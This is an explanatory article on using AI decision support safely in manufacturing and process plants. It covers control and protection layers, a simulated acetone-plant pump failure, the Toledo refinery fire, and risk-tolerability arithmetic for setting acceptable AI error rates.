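# Safe AI decision support for manufacturing plant operators

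## How a plant is controlled and where AI advice enters

AI decision support for manufacturing is software that gives plant operators information, diagnoses faults or recommends actions. The operator, who works in the control room or on the shop floor, decides whether to act. Automatic controls already handle most routine operation in refineries, chemical works and many factories. Operators matter most when something breaks, and a wrong decision then can kill someone or wreck a furnace.

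Most of the published evidence comes from process plants, which move liquids, gases and slurries through connected vessels around the clock. Results from a refinery may not apply to a machine shop or an assembly line, which makes separate parts and can often pause between them.

### One failed pump

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a small chemical plant in enough detail to follow a single breakdown minute by minute. The plant turns isopropanol, a solvent, into about four tonnes of acetone an hour. A heated reactor feeds a distillation column, a tower of ten trays in which acetone rises as vapour and isopropanol runs to the bottom. The vapour from the top condenses and collects in a drum, and a pump sends part of the liquid back to the top tray. The column needs this returning liquid, called reflux, to separate the two chemicals. A second pump is on standby.

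Ten minutes into the simulation the reflux pump stops.

The basic control system responds first. It consists of the automatic loops that hold temperatures, pressures, flows and levels at their targets in normal running. This plant has eight, and each compares one measurement with its target every minute and adjusts one flow or heat supply. Such loops cope well with small disturbances. When the cooling water warmed by three degrees, the column's pressure strayed by no more than 0.011 bar while the loop opened the water valve from about 60% to 69%. A dead pump is another matter. The loop for the top tray's temperature works by varying the reflux, so its output changes as the tray heats up, and no liquid comes. Starting the standby pump is outside its reach. (Many real plants start standby pumps automatically; in this one the job falls to the operator.)

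Next, an alarm alerts the operator that a reading has crossed a limit or a machine has stopped. The simulated plant has 22 alarms, and pump failures get the top priority. An alarm doesn't include a remedy, and acknowledging it changes nothing in the plant. One fault may also set off several alarms at once, so the operator has to work out the cause.

An operator who finds the failed pump and starts the standby can restore the column to normal operation. Simulated AI agents that did this generally kept the plant running. If nobody acts, the safety instrumented system shuts the plant down 6.9 minutes after the pump stops. This system is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that brings the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. Engineers call such an automatic shutdown a trip. Here, the trip occurs when too little liquid remains on the bottom tray, and it cuts the feed,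 the steam and the reactor's heating. Other pump failures allow more time: about 12 minutes for the pump that draws off the acetone, 39 for the one at the bottom of the column and 71 for the feed pump.

A trip protects against the hazards its designers listed, at the limits they chose, but it does not repair faulty equipment. In another of the simulated faults, the reactor's hydrogen vent can open to only 20%, even if the control loop and the trip logic both signal it to open fully. The simulation is easier than a real plant in one respect, because its trip logic uses the true state of the process and is therefore unaffected by faulty sensors.

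In *Control systems*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) separates control within normal limits from automatically detecting and stopping a hazard. A third function is to prevent automatic or manual control actions that might start a hazard. This function matters for AI advice because an operator who follows a bad recommendation is taking a manual action that might start one.

A relief valve usually backs up the trip. It opens mechanically when pressure exceeds its setting, without software or a person. Vyas and Mercangöz model one only on the reactor, so their reflux pump failure does not involve it. In a real column, if the trip also failed and steam kept boiling the liquid, pressure could rise until a relief valve opened. The valve can save the vessel, but the material it releases can be dangerous if it is not discharged somewhere safe. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation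 Board (CSB), a federal accident investigator, describes one such case in *Hazards Posed by Discharges from Emergency Pressure-Relief Systems*. A relief system at a BASF reactor discharged flammable chemicals into the plant, where the vapour reached an ignition source and exploded.

Engineers call a safeguard a protection layer if it can stop an accident even when the other safeguards fail, and they set numerical limits on how often each layer may fail. AI advice enters between the alarm and the operator's response. It can make that response faster or better, but it cannot stop an accident by itself.

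### Why the abnormal situation is left to people

The CSB defines an abnormal situation as a disturbance "with which the basic process control system cannot cope", as Hydrocarbon Processing's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board issues final report into fatal 2022 fire* (2024) quotes it. The definition comes from the board's inquiry into a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, on 20 September 2022.

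The refinery's problems had begun the night before. Inspectioneering reported in *BP's Toledo refinery hit by multiple problems, leak before fire, agency finds* (2023) that a relief valve opened at 3:20 a.m. and again at 8 a.m., when another valve upstream opened and began to vibrate. The shaking pipework leaked 63,625 pounds of naphtha, a flammable petroleum liquid, before the emergency team isolated the leak. That evening, according to the CSB's *Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Refinery* (2023), liquid naphtha filled a drum that normally held only vapour, then overflowed through the vapour pipes to boilers and furnaces. The operators had no procedure for liquid in that drum, according to an account of the inquiry by AIHA (2024), an American association of workplace-health specialists. They had also faced more than 3,700 alarms in twelve hours, with as many as 281 in a single ten-minute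 period, although the CSB says a person can respond to no more than ten in that time.

Workers then released naphtha from a pressurised vessel onto the ground, and the vapour caught fire and killed two of them. The workers may have believed the vessel held a mixture of amine and water, according to Safety+Health's *Fatal chemical release prompts safety board's call for 'preventive safeguards'*.

If that is what happened, a correct diagnosis on a screen might have saved them, which is the strongest case for decision support. But the CSB found that a high-level interlock, fixed logic that closes the feed valve when the liquid rises too far, would have stopped the overflow automatically. In a *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, it asks the refinery for engineered controls that "do not rely solely on human intervention". Decision support relies on a human to act, so it cannot replace a missing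 interlock.

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) gives a structural reason why engineers do not automate the whole response. Holding a temperature reduces to a formula whose behaviour engineers can prove, but every layer of ordinary automation depends on the plant staying within the range its designers planned for. An abnormal situation takes the plant out of that range. Someone then has to notice the departure, infer its cause from incomplete and contradictory measurements, decide whether and how to correct it, and begin an orderly shutdown if no correction will work.

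Operators do this work because older kinds of automation could not, but they do not necessarily do it well. They get little practice with rare faults, as Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) point out in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, and under stress they often rely on memory instead of the written procedure.

### The steps of authority

The table uses the failed reflux pump to show five levels of authority that software can have in the operator's response.

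| Step | What the software does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Shows that the drum level and the top temperature have left their usual pattern | Finds the cause, chooses a response and carries it out |
| Diagnosing | Names the reflux pump as the likeliest cause and lists the evidence | Checks the diagnosis, chooses a response and carries it out |
| Recommending | Proposes starting the standby pump | Judges the proposal and starts the pump |
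| Acting after approval | Prepares the start command and sends it once the operator agrees | Approves or refuses |
| Acting alone | Starts the standby pump | Watches, and steps in if there is time |

Software that informs, diagnoses or recommends is decision support. Software that acts after approval is a borderline case, because a person still decides but the software carries out the command. If the operator approves everything, the software is in effect acting alone.

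*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, draws a coarser distinction, between passive systems that make recommendations and active ones that directly influence control. The agencies urge caution with active systems because a problem can escalate before the operator notices it, and they advise plants to limit active control without a human in the loop. Specialists disagree about whether a person must approve each action. Alhazmi, who works for the Saudi chemical company SABIC, reports a simulation in which a language model adjusted targets and switched on ready-made protective functions without human approval, though a separate program checked each choice. With the best-performing settings, the simulated plant stayed within its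 limits in all 39 test runs, against 24 with basic control alone.

An AI system with less authority can still cause harm, even if it only gives operators information. CISA warns that false alarms from AI add to the operator's mental load and can lead to mistakes. At Toledo, operators would have received any unreliable AI messages on top of 281 alarms in ten minutes.

### Rules, trained models and language models

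People use the term AI for several kinds of software, which fail in different ways.

Fixed rules are logic that engineers write out in advance, such as closing a valve when the level passes a set mark. CISA counts the ordinary logic of industrial controllers and one class of safety instrumented systems as fixed rules. The same readings always produce the same output, and engineers can test every line. But the rules don't cover cases their writers did not foresee.

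A predictive model learns patterns from plant data. To build the fault monitor in their simulated plant, Vyas and Mercangöz took 3,040 snapshots of normal running and fitted a model of how 42 signals move together. For each new snapshot the monitor calculates

Q = ‖z − ẑ‖²

where z stands for the actual readings, put on a common scale, and ẑ for the closest set of readings that fits the learned pattern. A large Q means that the usual relations between the signals have broken down. Another score measures how far the plant has moved within the pattern. When either one stays above its threshold for three snapshots in a row, half a minute apart, the monitor reports a fault. In a separate test it confirmed a failed reflux pump within 2.0 minutes, and it needed 8.5 minutes for a vent valve that was losing capacity gradually. Such a monitor detects that the plant has left its normal pattern. It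 does not name the cause, though the signals that contribute most to the score give a clue. CISA adds that models of this kind can lose accuracy when the production process changes.

Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, read and write text, so they can use an alarm list, a procedure and a description of the plant together. Many can also call tools, which means sending a request to another program, such as a simulator, and using the result. In Alhazmi's experiment, the model could try out an action on a simulator before proposing it. He also tested a fixed rule table with the same information and permitted actions. In the 15 runs where basic control failed, the rule table kept the plant within its limits as well as the language model did, but it identified the cause in only 2 runs, while the model did so in all 15. The study counted the model's diagnosis as correct if it named the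 right fault at least once during a run. The rules were enough to keep this plant running, but the language model would be much more useful to an operator who has to decide what to repair.

Language models can produce plausible but false statements, and they can give different answers to the same question because their makers usually build in some randomness. CISA concludes that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. It places them mostly in business offices, with predictive models nearer the machinery. CISA published that guidance in December 2025, before Alhazmi's results, but those results come from one simulated process and are weak evidence for overturning it.

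Real designs combine different kinds of software. In one version of the acetone study, a trained monitor detects the fault, fixed rules rank the likely causes, and a language model proposes the action. The kind of software is also a poor guide to its authority. A trip is fixed logic that acts alone, while a language model that only summarises the alarm list has hardly any authority.

### Harm that nobody can undo

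An irreversible consequence is harm or loss that no later action can undo. The clearest examples are injuries and releases of dangerous material. The Toledo fire killed two people, and the company estimated that over 23,000 pounds of naphtha escaped and that the damage came to $597 million, according to the CSB's *Status Change Summary*.

Staff can also disable or bypass protective equipment. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2019) describes a plant that used steam pressure to push a slurry through its pipes. After a partial power failure, the pressure rose dangerously, and the accident caused tens of millions of dollars in damage. The plant had several protection layers, but its staff had put the pressure control in manual, bypassed the high-pressure interlock and disabled the relief valves.

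Ruined product is the usual loss in machining. Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing*, study titanium rotor blades whose finished surface has to match the design to within thousandths of an inch. A blade may come out wrong because the tool has worn, the machine strayed from its path or the blade bent under the cutter. If the engineer corrects for the wrong cause, the result is scrap, rework or a damaged tool. Scrapping a blade need not hurt anyone, but the metal that was cut away can't be restored.

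These losses differ enormously in gravity, and a plant should not judge advice about them by one standard. What they share is a point of no return, the moment after which no available action prevents the irreversible consequence. It comes earlier than the accident itself, because every remedy takes time to work. Operators and software can estimate how long a reading will take to reach a limit by dividing the remaining distance by the present speed:

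τ = |L − x| / |ẋ|

Here x is the reading, L is the limit and ẋ is the rate at which the reading is approaching the limit. If a column trips at 1.35 bar and its pressure is 1.20 bar and rising by 0.01 bar a minute, τ is 15 minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz use this estimate but caution that it is not a validated forecast of when a trip will occur, since the rate may change. It also measures the time left until the reading reaches the limit, and the last useful moment to act comes before then.

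For the reflux pump, time is short even though the end point is only a trip. Detection may take 2.0 of the 6.9 minutes available, which leaves 294 seconds for the software to produce its advice and for the operator to read it, believe it and start the pump. In the acetone study, the average time for one decision ranged from about 8 seconds to 405 seconds, depending on the model and on how the system checked its proposals. The longest average exceeds the time left after detection. The experiments do not show the effect of this delay, because the simulation was paused while the software worked.

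A wrong recommendation can also use up the time available to respond. When the reflux drum leaked, one language model lowered the target for the liquid level, which drew out more liquid. The plant tripped about 13 minutes after the leak began; with no intervention it would have run for about 36. A dangerous error is a wrong or missing recommendation that moves the plant towards an irreversible consequence if the operator follows it. Here the model's command was valid but moved the plant in that direction until the trip shut it down.

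Sometimes no good action remains by the time the fault is clear. In four scenarios in which the condenser lost its cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz tried a catalogue of actions one at a time, starting when the fault was detected. None kept the plant within its safety limits, though a combination might have. If no combination would work either, the right advice is to stop trying to save production and call for help or shut down.

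### When stopping is not safe

Alhazmi argues that a chemical plant lacks the easy fallback of a driverless train, which can simply halt. Shutting down and starting up take the process through temperatures, pressures and flows that never occur in steady running, and accidents concentrate in those periods. His scoring also counts an orderly shutdown as a failure. That suits a study of how to keep a plant running, but in a safety test it would penalise software for shutting the plant down at the right time.

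The slurry plant is a more severe example. Its material tended to solidify when it stopped moving, and the staff had disabled the safeguards to keep it moving. "If in doubt, stop" would not have been a simple rule to follow there, but running without an interlock or relief valves was far worse.

Even a trip has to leave some things running. In the simulated acetone plant, the reaction and the incoming feed both absorb heat, so at the first high-pressure limit the safety instrumented system stops the heating and opens the vents but lets the feed continue. It cuts the feed back only at a higher limit. Advice to stop is useful only if it specifies what to stop and in what order. Stopping a machine tool is mostly less risky, since it usually ruins no more than the part in it.

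### Systems in use

There are few public accounts of AI advice in working factories, and they describe less critical tasks than handling emergencies. A 2026 column in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, describes two cases taken from a World Economic Forum report.

ACG, a pharmaceutical firm based in Mumbai, makes more than 5,000 product variants, some of them on equipment more than six decades old. Settings used to depend on the experience of whoever set up the machine. The company trained predictive models on over two years of its own records, and these now recommend initial settings before production starts. Operators enter the settings and later help refine them. The company claims that the settings are "optimal" and right first time, but the column gives no figures for yield or wrong recommendations.

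Schneider Electric, an electrical and automation equipment maker outside the process industries, gives new technicians glasses that display manuals, live diagnostics and suggested solutions. The technicians are expected to verify and improve the suggestions. The company says the system has halved training time for new technicians, but it has an interest in the result because it sells industrial automation, and the column cites no independent measurement. Faster training also would not show that the diagnoses are correct.

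Hoang and colleagues describe their rotor-blade system in more technical detail, but it is a research testbed. The system combines scans of 16 blades with simulations of the cutting. Ordinary programs calculate the numbers, while language models route the questions and check the answers. The system then recommends corrections to the tool's path for an engineer to approve. In simulation, these corrections reduced the predicted surface error from about a hundredth of an inch to about a thousandth over most of the blade.

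## Setting the error rate a plant can accept

Even if ACG and Schneider Electric published how often their systems give wrong advice, a plant would still have to decide what error rate it can accept. That rate depends on the accident a wrong recommendation could cause, and safety engineers can calculate it with a method they already use for valves, alarms and people.

### What a benchmark score assumes

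A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and the score is usually the share that a model gets right, so every error counts equally. Suppose two AI systems each misjudge 5 faults out of 100 and score 95%. One recommends five unnecessary pump inspections, while the other recommends four and once advises the operator to keep filling a tank that is about to overflow.

Judging a system by its average result also means letting good results make up for bad ones. This is reasonable for energy use forecasts, where a high forecast on Monday offsets a low one on Tuesday. It is not reasonable when one bad recommendation can ruin a furnace, because 95 good ones do not undo the damage.

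Many tests also allow repeated attempts. A model that solves a problem four times out of five has a 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, chance of solving it at least once in three independent attempts. Alhazmi's scoring of diagnoses was similarly generous, since it required only one right answer per run. Such scoring suits a study of what a model can work out, but an operator who acts on a wrong first diagnosis may not get another attempt. The risk also adds up over a year. If 5% of recommendations are dangerous errors, the chance of getting through 50 decisions without one is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

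### How often an accident may happen

The calculation starts from the tolerable frequency, which is how often per year the plant's owner and regulator accept that a given accident may happen. Regulators have not always published such figures. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that HSE issue guidelines on tolerable risk, and HSE later did.

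HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, divides the risks at major-hazard sites into three bands. A company must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. For a broadly acceptable risk, following up-to-date good practice is normally enough. A company may run a risk between these two bands only if it has reduced the risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

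The figures below come from Risktec, a risk consultancy, and from *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009). The group wrote its guidance after a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in England and the vapour exploded.

| Risk | Highest tolerable frequency | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a particular worker, from all hazards at work | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 1 million years |
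| Death of a particular member of the public | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 1 million years |
| One accident scenario that kills one person | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| One accident scenario that kills 2 to 10 people | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 1 million years |
| One accident scenario that kills 11 to 50 people | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 10 million years |
| Catastrophic pollution | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 1 million years |

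A scenario here means one specific accident, such as the overflow of one tank. The group also quotes an HSE limit for a whole site, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

These figures are conventions. According to Risktec, HSE chose the limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers because it roughly matched the risk in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing, so the limit is lenient for a petrochemical plant. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people*, the usual source for such limits in Britain, explains how the regulator reaches its own decisions and does not set rules for companies. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that people who use the targets often get them wrong.

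Meeting the number is only part of the duty. HSE expects good practice as a minimum, whatever the risk estimate, so a plant with a low calculated accident rate for AI advice would still have to fit an interlock that comparable plants have. The company must then ask what more it could do to reduce the risk, and why it has not done it. It may reject a measure because of its cost only if that cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In 2008 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million. On that basis, preventing an accident that kills one person every 10,000 years is worth £165 a year. HSE mentions a suggested upper factor of 10 for gross disproportion, which would raise the justified spending to £1,650 a year, before counting clean-up costs and lost equipment.

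HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* directs its inspectors to a fuller set of tests for unusual activities that lack established good practice and for activities that could end in disaster. AI advice in a refinery falls into both categories.

### From the accident to the safeguards

Layer of protection analysis compares the expected frequency of an accident with the tolerable frequency. The analyst picks one accident, estimates how often an event that could cause it occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each protection layer fails. If the result is above the tolerable frequency, the plant needs another layer or a more reliable one.

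The Process Safety Leadership Group gives the example of a task that someone performs once a week, with a 0.01 probability of a particular error. The error then occurs 52 × 0.01 = 0.52 times a year, or about once every two years. Suppose it can lead to an accident with a tolerable frequency of once in 10,000 years, and that a second operator's response to an independent alarm fails one time in ten. Without a trip, the accident would still happen 0.52 × 0.1 = 0.052 times a year, so the trip may fail at most 0.0001 / 0.052, or about 0.2%, of the times it is needed.

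If the person who made the error also answers the alarm, the simplest form of the method gives no credit for the alarm. The trip is then allowed to fail in at most 0.02% of cases.

Engineers express such requirements as safety integrity levels (SILs), which come from IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems. The first edition (IEC, 2003), replaced in 2016, defined four levels. A SIL 1 function fails between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 of the times the plant needs it, and each higher level is ten times stricter, up to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 for SIL 4. In the weekly task, the trip needs SIL 2 if a second operator watches the alarm and SIL 3 if not. IEC tells designers to avoid SIL 4 where they reasonably can, because it is difficult to achieve and maintain. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, tries to avoid even SIL 3 and to combine several separate layers.

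A supplier cannot convert a benchmark score into a SIL. SILs apply to a complete safety function, from sensor to valve, and the IEC cautions that engineers can assess many systematic causes of failure only qualitatively. A systematic failure recurs whenever the conditions that cause it recur. Many AI model errors are systematic, so a model's error rate depends heavily on which situations arise in the plant.

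### From the safeguards to the AI's error rate

Similar arithmetic gives a limit for AI advice:

F = N × e × a × q

F is the number of accidents per year. N is the number of decisions per year in which a wrong recommendation could lead to this accident, and e is the share of recommendations for those decisions that are dangerous errors. The operator follows a dangerous error with probability a, and the remaining protection then fails with probability q. The Process Safety Leadership Group also treats human error as a probability per task, but counts equipment failures per year.

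The following inputs are illustrative and do not come from a real plant. Suppose the AI gives advice on 50 such decisions a year (N = 50), the operator follows half of its dangerous errors (a = 0.5), and the trip fails one time in 100 (q = 0.01). The tolerable frequency is 1 in 10,000 years. Then

e ≤ 0.0001 / (50 × 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.0004

The AI may make at most one dangerous error in 2,500 decisions. A system with 95% accuracy could make one in 20 (e = 0.05). The accident frequency would then be 50 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0125 a year, or one accident in 80 years, which is 125 times the acceptable frequency.

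The acceptable error rate depends strongly on which safeguards protect the plant when the advice is wrong. The table holds the other inputs constant and uses the lowest failure probability a plant may claim for each safeguard.

| Remaining protection | q | Highest acceptable e |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.000004 |
| Ordinary alarm or basic control function | 0.1 | 0.00004 |
| SIL 1 trip | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
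| SIL 2 trip | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SIL 3 trip | 0.0001 | 0.04 |

Each one-level increase in the trip's safety integrity level (SIL) allows the AI to make ten times as many dangerous errors. Even with a SIL 3 trip, an AI with a 5% dangerous error rate would exceed the limit. With no protection layer behind the advice, showing with 95% confidence that the AI meets the limit would take about 750,000 tests without a dangerous error.

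Each AI mistake that the operator follows puts an extra demand on the trip, which is a reason not to rely on the trip to absorb those mistakes. In the example with e = 0.05, the trip would have to act 1.25 times a year because of bad advice alone. The designers may have planned for far fewer demands, and IEC requires plants to check in operation the demand rate they assumed. A sudden rise in trips after the AI goes into service would be an early sign that e or a is too high.

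The analyst can also get N wrong. N should include only decisions where bad advice could cause the accident in question. If a system answers 10,000 routine questions a year and gives advice on 50 dangerous situations, the analyst can learn almost nothing about its error rate on those 50 from its error rate over all 10,050 cases.

The tolerable frequency also has to cover every cause of the accident, including failed valves and operators' own mistakes. If the plant allots a tenth of it to AI advice, the limit on e falls from 0.0004 to 0.00004. Companies have failed to divide a target in this way for ordinary equipment. After Buncefield, HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* examined early studies of fuel tanks and found that a common failing was applying a target for all hazards to a single event.

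Analysts sometimes reduce the result further by multiplying it by the probability that someone is nearby when the accident happens. The Process Safety Leadership Group warns against this if people would be sent to investigate a suspected leak. The warning applies to AI advice such as "check the pump on site", because following it puts someone in the danger zone.

The formula also works for purely financial losses. Suppose bad advice can ruin a furnace, no protection layer would prevent it (q = 1), and the owner accepts one ruined furnace in 20 years, or 0.05 a year. With the same N and a, e may be at most 0.05 / (50 × 0.5) = 0.002. At e = 0.05, bad advice would ruin 1.25 furnaces a year. The owner has to choose the tolerable frequency because the group's guidance leaves purely financial risks to the company.

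Machining can often accept higher error rates because a single loss is smaller. A shop might cut 500 parts a year with AI advice on each, follow half the bad advice and accept five scrapped parts a year. It could then tolerate an e of 0.02, which is 50 times the limit in the first example, even though it has no protection layer.

### How much credit a safeguard may get

The IEC standard limits how far a plant may rely on safeguards outside the safety instrumented system. If the basic control system does not meet the standard's design requirements, a plant that counts it as a protection layer must assume that it fails more than one time in ten, and so reduces the risk by less than a factor of 10. The analyst must also assume that the basic control system causes a dangerous failure at least once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

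The Process Safety Leadership Group does not allow a better figure even if the plant's own records seem to support one. It explains that minor changes to a basic control system's hardware and software may not get the rigorous review that a safety instrumented system gets. AI software raises the same concern because a supplier may update or retrain a model after the plant has tested it.

A plant cannot avoid the limit by adding many ordinary safeguards. The group allows credit for at most two functions of the basic control system in one scenario, or one if a failure of that system started the accident. It also wants each function to have its own sensors and valves, because these parts contribute most to failures. According to a Kenexis podcast, the later edition of the standard keeps the ceiling of 10 and a limit of two per scenario. The consultant Ed Marszal adds in the podcast that a spare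 controller on hot standby does not count as a redundant safeguard. Kenexis reports elsewhere that the 2016 edition also singles out accidents for which instrumented safeguards must together reduce the risk 10,000-fold or more.

The group's guidance does not mention AI, but it covers similar software that some fuel depots use to schedule transfers, warn of a stuck gauge or alert the operator when a tank is nearly full. The group calls these aids useful but does not count them as protection layers, because they usually depend on the same operator who has to stop the transfer. A plant may use them only to support the reliability it claims for that operator. The group also asks analysts to look for cases where the operator has come to rely on the software to know when to act.

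AI decision support belongs in the same category. Its dangerous errors are counted in full as new causes of accidents, but its help counts for little, because a plant may not claim a failure probability below 0.1 for an ordinary alarm and the response to it, however good the operator becomes with the AI's assistance. A plant that wants more credit has to build and assess the whole alarm function to IEC 61511, including the operator's ability to notice, diagnose, plan and act. Even then, the group agrees with an industry guide on alarms that a plant cannot claim more than SIL 1 for a function that depends on an operator.

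This is conservative and may understate the benefit of a good system, but it's the right default until such systems have long operating records. A plant that reduced its other protection because it had AI advice would be relying on the part of the calculation with the weakest evidence.

### One faulty instrument

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose a tank's level gauge sticks at a low reading, and the AI uses that reading to recommend more filling. The operator checks the advice against the same gauge and agrees, so a is close to 1. If the trip also uses that gauge, it cannot detect the high level, and q is 1. The tank will then overflow about as often as the gauge sticks during filling, even if the AI, the operator and the trip rarely fail for other reasons.

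A small share of such cases is enough to break the limit. Let c be the share of dangerous errors that come from an instrument on which the AI, the operator and the trip all depend. The formula becomes

F = N × e × [(1 − c) × a × q + c]

In the first example, with e at its limit of 0.0004, a c of 0.01 triples the accident frequency, from 1 in 10,000 years to about 1 in 3,300. If c is 0.1, the frequency is about 1 in 480 years, or 21 times the accident frequency limit.

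IEC therefore requires designers to look for common causes of failure between protection layers, and between those layers and the basic control system. If one device serves both the control system and the trip, and its failure would create the need for the trip, the plant must show by analysis that the overall risk is acceptable. Separate devices can still fail together. IEC gives the example of process material that could plug both a relief valve and the sensors of the safety instrumented system.

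The same caution applies when the operator checks the AI. The Process Safety Leadership Group says that a checker who uses the same information as the person doing the task will repeat any error that comes from that information, so the check has no benefit. Its example is a colleague who confirms that a valve is closed but relies on the first person to point out which valve. A checker may also assume that an experienced colleague is right, and someone who expects a check may take less care. An operator who compares the AI's advice only with the readings the AI used is likely to repeat any error that comes from those readings, and so is a second AI with the same data.

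An operator needs some evidence from a source the AI did not use. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against alternative sources, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. For the tank, the operator could measure the level by hand, though the trip still needs its own gauge.

### Deciding on one irreversible action

The accident formula sets a limit over many years. An operator also needs a rule for a single action, such as dumping a batch that may be about to overheat. Suppose the action brings a benefit B if the diagnosis behind it is right and causes a loss L if it is wrong, and the probability that it is right is p. The expected value of acting is

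pB − (1 − p)L

If doing nothing has a value of zero, acting is better only when

p > L / (L + B)

If the possible loss equals the benefit, the operator needs to be more than 50% sure. If the loss is 100 times the benefit, the threshold rises to 100/101, or about 99%. The rule requires a probability that matches how often such diagnoses turn out to be right, and a language model's stated confidence may not match that rate.

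This rule shares a weakness with benchmark scores, because an expected value averages gains and losses. A plant that took fifty irreversible actions a year, each with a 99% chance of being correct, would take a wrong one every two years on average. Where a wrong action can kill, the plant must also meet the annual accident limit.

The rule also leaves out the option of finding out more before acting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced this idea into environmental economics. Their problem was whether to develop a piece of land now or preserve it for the time being, when development is permanent and its future benefits are uncertain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with two periods. The value of keeping the choice open is

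E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]} ≥ 0

B₂ is the benefit in the second period, with 1 for developed land and 0 for preserved land, and θ is what is still unknown. E is the average over the possible values of θ. On the left, the owner learns θ and then picks the better option, while on the right the owner has to pick in advance, using averages. Choosing after learning can never be worse on average, so the difference is never negative.

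This value can be large in a plant. Suppose L = 100B and the operator is 99.5% sure of the diagnosis, which is above the threshold. Acting now is worth 0.995B − 0.005 × 100B, or 0.495B. If a laboratory sample would settle the question, waiting for it and acting only if the diagnosis is right is worth 0.995B. Waiting is therefore better if the delay loses less than 0.5B. More generally, when p is above the threshold, a decisive check is worth (1 − p)L.

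Fisher stresses that waiting has this value only if it brings information. An operator who delays without taking a sample or reading another gauge gains nothing. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's original case assumes information arrives with time, whether or not the owner develops the land. A plant operator may have to act to get information, such as by moving a valve slightly and watching the flow. A small, reversible test may then be better than waiting or acting in full.

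Sometimes waiting is the irreversible choice. The OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that irreversibility can affect both the costs and the benefits of a decision. When a plant is heading for a point of no return, doing nothing no longer has a value of zero, and B has to include the value of preventing an accident by acting promptly. If an unnecessary shutdown would cost L and the accident it might prevent would cost ten times as much, the threshold for shutting down falls to 1/11, or about 9%. An operator who waited for 99% certainty would be treating an unnecessary shutdown as worse than the accident.

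If there is time to learn more before acting, the plant should know exactly how much. The Process Safety Leadership Group gives the example of a tank 20 metres high that fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. The high-level alarm sounds 0.28 metres below the top, seven minutes before the tank would overflow. The operator has five minutes to stop the flow before the liquid reaches the trip level, and the trip needs the last two minutes. The time for the AI to produce its advice, for any extra check it recommends and for the operator to respond must all fit into those five minutes. The group advises planning for the slowest likely response, including that of a new operator or an experienced one who has never seen this alarm.

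### Operators make errors too

A supplier might object that operators also make mistakes, so an AI system only needs to make fewer. Published figures partly support this. The Process Safety Leadership Group uses an error probability of 0.01 in its weekly task and allows no better than 0.1 for the response to an ordinary alarm. A limit of 0.0004 for an AI looks harsh by comparison.

The 0.01 is an input to a worked example, and the 0.1 limits what a plant may claim for the whole alarm function, including the sensor and the valve. Neither figure comes from measuring real operators. Specialists estimate the error rate for a particular control-room task using methods such as THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction) and HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique). An analyst typically starts from a general probability for that type of task and adjusts it for conditions such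 as badly labelled valves, a single shared radio channel or a high proportion of new staff. HSE's review of the fuel-tank studies found that companies' estimates of human error were too optimistic, and the group warns that performance may get worse in an emergency.

Even if these rates are accurate, they do not justify a looser limit for the AI. Suppose operators without AI get 1% of the 50 yearly decisions wrong and the trip again fails one time in 100. The accident frequency is then 50 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year, or one in 200 years, which is 50 times too high. An AI that only matched the operators would leave the risk intolerable. If 1% is realistic, the plant needs a better trip or fewer such decisions, with or without AI.

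Safety depends on how often decisions go wrong when operators use the AI, so comparing the AI's error rate with the operators' is also the wrong test. With AI advice, the share of decisions that go wrong is e × a + r, where e is the AI's error rate, a is the share of its errors that operators follow, and r is the rate of errors that operators still make for other reasons. Suppose operators alone go wrong in 1% of decisions and the AI in 0.8%. If operators follow half of the AI's errors, it adds 0.4 percentage points, so it has to prevent more than 40% of the operators' own errors to make the plant safer. It could easily prevent fewer if it does well on common faults, which operators would have handled anyway, and badly on rare ones.

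AI errors can also spread further than human ones. A tired operator's misjudgement affects one shift, while a flaw in a model can affect every shift at every plant that runs the same version.

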